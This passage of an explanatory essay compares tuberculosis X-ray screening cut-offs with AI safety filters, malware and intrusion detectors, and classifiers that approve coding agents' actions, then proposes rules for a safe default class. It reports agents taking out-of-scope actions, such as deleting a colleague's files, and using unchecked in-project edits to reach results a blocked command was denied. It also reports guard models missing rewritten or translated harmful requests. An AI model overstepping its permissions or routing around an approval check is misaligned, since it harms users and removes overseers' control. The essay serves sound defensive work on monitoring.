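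That is a good argument against the two most pessimistic rows, but the simple method is too optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge. They estimate that about five ineligible people had undetected tuberculosis, which would make sensitivity at most 4% too high. This assumes that the field clinicians recognised tuberculosis on X-rays equally well in people with and without symptoms. They may not have, even though their instructions were to flag anything doubtful. In the rural South African programme described in *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, a radiologist read the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis as normal. In Lesotho, 78 of the 142 known cases had no symptoms. If the clinicians had overlooked one in five cases without symptoms, the survey would have missed about 20. If all of those scored below 13, sensitivity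 at that cut-off would be 79%.

The survey provides little direct evidence on this point. For unknown reasons, 128 ineligible people had a sputum test, and none had tuberculosis. By the 3/n rule, their true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, which would mean about 260 missed cases among the 11,177.

*Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* applied a latent class model to Kenya's 2016 survey and estimated that CAD4TB version 6 has a specificity of 83.3% at 95% sensitivity, far better than the same version achieved in clinics. Some of that difference is real, because a survey includes many people with clear lungs. But only 8,966 of the 63,050 participants had a sputum test, so the sensitivity depends heavily on the latent class model. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (2026) argues that any such figure is best read as a measure of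 how closely a test agrees with the other tests and selection steps used alongside it.

Chen and colleagues recommend that a programme validating a cut-off either test everyone or test a random sample of the people who score below it and weight the results. In Manila, a random tenth of the people who scored below 28 would have been about 540 people. If three of them had tested positive, each would have represented ten cases, so the programme would have estimated about 30 missed cases and a sensitivity of 93%, with a plausible range from 82% to 98%. Raising the cut-off from 28 to 32 saved 402 tests, enough for three-quarters of that sample. WHO's toolkit mentions a cheaper check, in which a person rereads perhaps 10% of the X-rays that the software cleared, but a reader can't find disease that the X-ray doesn't show.

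## Specifying a safe default class for other AI systems

Several other kinds of AI system clear cases that nobody then examines. Chatbot companies use filters to label requests and answers as safe. Security products label network traffic and programs as benign. AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands) increasingly have a second model that approves their routine actions. In these systems "harmful" takes the place of "abnormal", so sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the system stops. The system can block a flagged case or pass it to a larger model, so a human may never see it.

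### Filters that label text as safe

A filter reads a request or an answer and lets it through unless it looks harmful. The language, the style of the requests, the local rules about harm and the underlying model can all change after the developer tunes the filter.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 existing filters on six older multilingual test sets and a new one covering 13 language settings. The new set contains plain requests and versions rewritten as professional or bureaucratic inquiries, with local detail added. The filter Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B had an F1 score of 0.85 on one older set and 0.27 on another.

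| Filter | Sensitivity, plain | Specificity, plain | Sensitivity, rewritten | Specificity, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 78% | 21% | 98% |
| Nemotron-8B | 59% | 84% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 40% | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 46% | 54% | 47% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, given the rule | 94% | 73% | 72% | 100% |

For the first three filters, sensitivity fell sharply while specificity rose, as happens when every score falls and the cut-off stays fixed. The rewritten requests correspond to subtle cases of disease, so this is also a spectrum effect. Llama-Guard-3-1B did no better than chance on either version of the requests.

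Some of the misses come from different definitions of "safe". Zhao and colleagues took their rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 jurisdictions, while most of the filters had learned a general list of harms. The last filter in the table received the relevant rule with each request, though it is also the largest of the five. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) adapted three filters to a deployer's policy without retraining them. In the best case, the adapted filter caught 81% of the unsafe content it had previously missed.

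Language affects some guard models far more than others. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.94 in English and 0.17 in Arabic for WildGuard, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 for Qwen3Guard-4B.

Filters can also learn where a text came from, as the pneumonia network learned to recognise Mount Sinai. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. The AUC was 0.996 with the prompts shuffled, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time. Six of the collections were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so the collection often indicated whether a prompt was malicious. Another classifier could identify a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time.

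The closest parallel to a tuberculosis software update comes from Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They studied small filters that read a language model's internal activity, with a cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the filter or cut-off. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never moved by more than 0.006, so the filters still ranked prompts about as well as before, but the old cut-off no longer reliably kept the false-alarm rate near 1%.

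### Detectors that label traffic or software as benign

An intrusion detector reads summaries of network connections, such as their size and timing, and clears those that do not look like an attack. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) shows how easily a test can overstate a detector's performance. When connections from a 2017 dataset were shuffled into training and test sets, the best F1 scores were about 0.999. A single attack produces many nearly identical connections, so shuffling puts some of them in both sets. When Campos held out whole attacks, the best score was 0.596. The same test on a corrected version of the data gave a best score of 0.949, so much of the drop came from faulty labels and processing.

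Detectors also failed when moved between networks. Campos trained three detectors on the 2017 data and tested them on a closely related collection from 2018, which used largely the same attack tools. They detected 24%, 37% and 68% of the attack traffic. When trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, they detected 30%, 40% and 63%. For the detector that caught 24%, about 99.6% of alarms were correct, so an operator who judged it by its alarms would have thought it excellent, even though it labelled three-quarters of the attack traffic as normal.

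Other studies report similar drops in performance. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes earlier work by Cantone and colleagues in which accuracy fell from nearly perfect on one network dataset to chance on three others. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a detector with 99.79% accuracy on one dataset did much worse on others.

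Malware data shifts mainly over time. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on the first two years. The results below are for the detector that did best on apps from those two years.

| Apps from | Malware missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 51% | 1.9% | 0.74 |
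| 2018–2025 | 64% | 1.3% | 0.78 |

The ranking itself had deteriorated, so a new cut-off could not have restored the early performance. False alarms became rarer as misses increased, so users would have had less to complain about. Vendors retrain real products, and the miss rates varied widely from year to year, so the table shows how badly a detector can perform without retraining rather than how a maintained product performs. Detectors can also degrade when they move to a new site. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) found that detectors trained on programs running in an isolated test environment did much worse on real computers. Training on data from real computers helped, but performance still fell far short of earlier evaluations.

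### Classifiers that approve an agent's actions

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. File reads, text searches and edits inside the user's project are always allowed, and users can review the edits later. Commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations.

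The classifier has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

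In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about which files or jobs the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of all actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier didn't check, but it also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload.

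In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code the same vague tasks. The permission checkers missed between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions.

| Agent | Out of scope, all actions checked | Out of scope, approved actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 of 76 (32%) | 13 of 46 (28%) |
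| Codex | 84 of 200 (42%) | 78 of 182 (43%) |
| Qwen Code | 35 of 84 (42%) | 28 of 62 (45%) |

On these tasks, approval gave almost no indication of whether an action was allowed. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the checkers had not been given the rule that forbade the action, which appeared in neither the request nor the agent's earlier results. Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating the permitted environment, owner and component or protected branches, and resubmitted the same actions. Misses on those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell.

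Facts about the targets, such as who owned a file, helped only when the rule was also supplied. Pooled over ten model settings, the miss rate was 58% with neither the rule nor the facts, about 60% with the facts alone, 9% with the rule alone, and 1% with both. The added sentence states the rule that the researchers used for labelling, so the 9% and 1% figures measure how well a checker performs when its user has stated the limits completely.

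Changing the language of a request can also change whether a guard model approves an action. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested this by translating only the user's request in 1,220 labelled steps and keeping every action identical. In Amharic, one small model's sensitivity fell by 7.4 percentage points. Mid-sized models tended to block more harmless steps, by up to 5 points. The largest models barely changed, but one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when the request was removed, so it was evidently stable across languages because it wasn't using the request.

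### A specification

The medical results suggest seven rules for a default class.

1. Define the class by what it contains. A program that clears any X-ray with low scores can clear a disease missing from its list. "Reads a file and changes nothing" describes a class, while "matched no rule" does not. In a test of 23 models on 2,643 synthetic agent actions, Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found that written boundaries with examples and counterexamples raised sensitivity for every model, by 5.5 to 26.1 points, and reduced false alarms for 21.

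2. Forward anything unfamiliar or unreadable. The Scottish eye-screening software missed no disease in London because it cleared none of the English photographs. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) lists several malware detectors that withhold a verdict on low-confidence files or pick out files unlike their training data. A low-confidence rule is insufficient by itself, because a network that has learned to look for medical devices can be confidently wrong about a patient who has fluid around the lungs but no device.

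3. Set the cut-off on local labelled cases, and again after every update. When CAD4TB changed from version 6 to version 7, an unchanged cut-off of 50 would have raised the share of tuberculosis cases missed from 3% to 10%. Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate by resetting the cut-off on stored harmless prompts. Checking sensitivity requires labelled harmful ones too.

4. State misses per cleared case as well as per case seen. In the British silent trial, serious misses were 0.05% of all X-rays but 0.25% of the cleared ones. Where harm is rare, the developer should also give sensitivity, since both shares will look tiny even for a poor filter.

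5. Read a random sample of cleared cases for as long as the system runs. The visa centres in the Emirates could tell that their first cut-off missed 6% of abnormal X-rays only because radiologists had read the cleared ones.

6. Treat a sudden change in the clearance rate as a warning. In Scottish breast screening, such jumps coincided with upgrades to the X-ray machines.

7. Exclude groups for which the ranking fails. No tuberculosis product reached 70% specificity at 90% sensitivity in people with HIV, even with a cut-off of their own. For a filter, the excluded group might be a language. For an approval classifier, it might be any request to delete things that does not say whose.

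Forwarding can also increase false alarms. When Yang and colleagues put a stronger model into Claude Code's checker, it refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and the product counts a refusal as a block. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but false alarms on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. Forwarding only the requests with middling scores takes less compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, with filters for requests to help with cyberattacks. A small filter clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a large language model. With the large model handling under 10% of requests, the pair missed fewer harmful ones than the large model did alone. Small filters trained on short requests had done badly on long ones, so Kramár and colleagues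 also had to redesign the filters.

Forwarding cases to humans is not always safe either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one planted dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests stopped about 5%. The testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers may do better on real projects. But a system that forwards too many cases will probably tire the people it relies on.

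Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Neither figure includes harm in unflagged sessions, which Anthropic could estimate by reviewing a random sample of them.

### A filter moves to a riskier setting

Suppose a developer tunes a filter on a service where 1% of requests are harmful. The filter stops 95% of harmful requests and lets through 98% of harmless ones. The developer then moves it to a service where 10% of requests are harmful. The table shows what happens to 100,000 requests at the first service, and at the second under three possible outcomes.

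| | First service | Second, nothing else changes | Second, harm is subtler | Second, all scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Harmless requests cleared | 97,020 | 88,200 | 88,200 | 89,550 |
| Harmful requests cleared | 50 | 500 | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| Clearance rate | 97.1% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| Misses per request seen | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3% | 7.5% |
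| Miss share | 0.05% | 0.56% | 3.3% | 7.7% |

If only prevalence changes, the share of cleared requests that are misses rises from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 177. The filter would need a sensitivity of 99.5% to restore the original rate without losing specificity.

The last column is the dangerous case because the filter misses three-quarters of the harmful requests but clears almost the same share of requests as before, so an alarm on the clearance rate doesn't go off. The figures are invented, but they are close to PolyGuard-Qwen's 21% and 98% on the rewritten requests.

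Having people read a random sample of cleared requests would reveal all three outcomes. In a sample of 1,000, the chance of finding three or more harmful requests is under 2% at the first service and 92% at the second, even if only prevalence has changed. Filters are easier to monitor in this way than medical software, because a busy filter clears 1,000 requests in minutes, while an average site in the British silent trial would have needed about five months to clear as many X-rays.

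### Where the analogy with medicine weakens

People who write malware alter their code to avoid detection, as Haque and colleagues note, and people who want harmful answers can reword their requests, whereas tuberculosis does not change its appearance in response to a clinic's software. A cut-off chosen on last month's labelled cases is reliable only if next month's cases resemble them, and opponents have a reason to make them differ. If they do differ, the measured miss share applies only to past cases, and a handful of successful attacks will not noticeably change the clearance rate. A narrow definition of the default class is more robust, because an opponent has to match a short list of harmless things instead of merely avoiding a list of known harms. Forwarding unfamiliar cases helps until opponents learn to imitate familiar ones. Random sampling remains useful if nobody can predict which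 cases people will read, since it can turn up a technique that the system clears with full confidence, but it will usually miss an attack that happens once.

Many of these fields also lack an independent check on their labels, such as the sputum test. Five language models labelled the *BabelSafe* requests, and human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, about as often as two radiologists agreed on whether an X-ray was normal. In *LAMDA*, an app counts as malware if at least four antivirus engines flag it and as benign if none does. Haque and colleagues discarded apps flagged by one to three engines. This removes doubtful cases, but any malware that every engine missed is still labelled benign. Such label errors carry over into local cut-offs and miss shares. These measures are still worth having, as they were for "normal" chest X-rays, but a reported miss share of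 0.05% means little if the labels are wrong for 1% of cleared cases. Labels are easier to verify for agents than for filters, because a program can often check afterwards whether a deleted file belonged to somebody else instead of relying on another opinion about the command.

Whether an action is harmless can depend on facts outside the action. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a user asked for the deletion of old experiment files, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's. The checker approved the command, then blocked the identical command once the request limited the job to the user's own files. Radiologists face a mild version of this problem when they ask what is normal for a particular patient. Agents face it routinely, because each new request changes what is allowed. Neither a cut-off calibrated on last week's sessions nor a better model can supply a missing permission. The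 definition rule still works if it covers the action, its target and the authority for it together. The forwarding rule needs extending to treat a missing permission as something unreadable. Ji and colleagues' results also show the risk of defining the class by the type of action alone. Edits inside a project were exempt from checking, and agents used them to get the same result as a blocked command.

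Finally, some misses do far more harm than others. In medicine, a missed cancer matters more than a missed rib fracture, but a command can affect a whole company at once. On Anthropic's 0-to-10 harm scale, overwriting a scratch file is 0, deleting rows from a production database is 7, and leaking all of a company's source code is 10. Suppose one miss in 500 does 5,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Those rare misses then account for 91% of the total harm, yet a sample of 20 misses has a 96% chance of containing none of them. Excluding cases can control that risk, which the miss share and random sampling cannot, if the operator excludes by consequence as well as by group and never clears certain actions, however low they score. Anthropic has moved in this direction with "hard denies", which its classifier is designed never to approve and which include sending code or secrets to outside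 parties. It also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.
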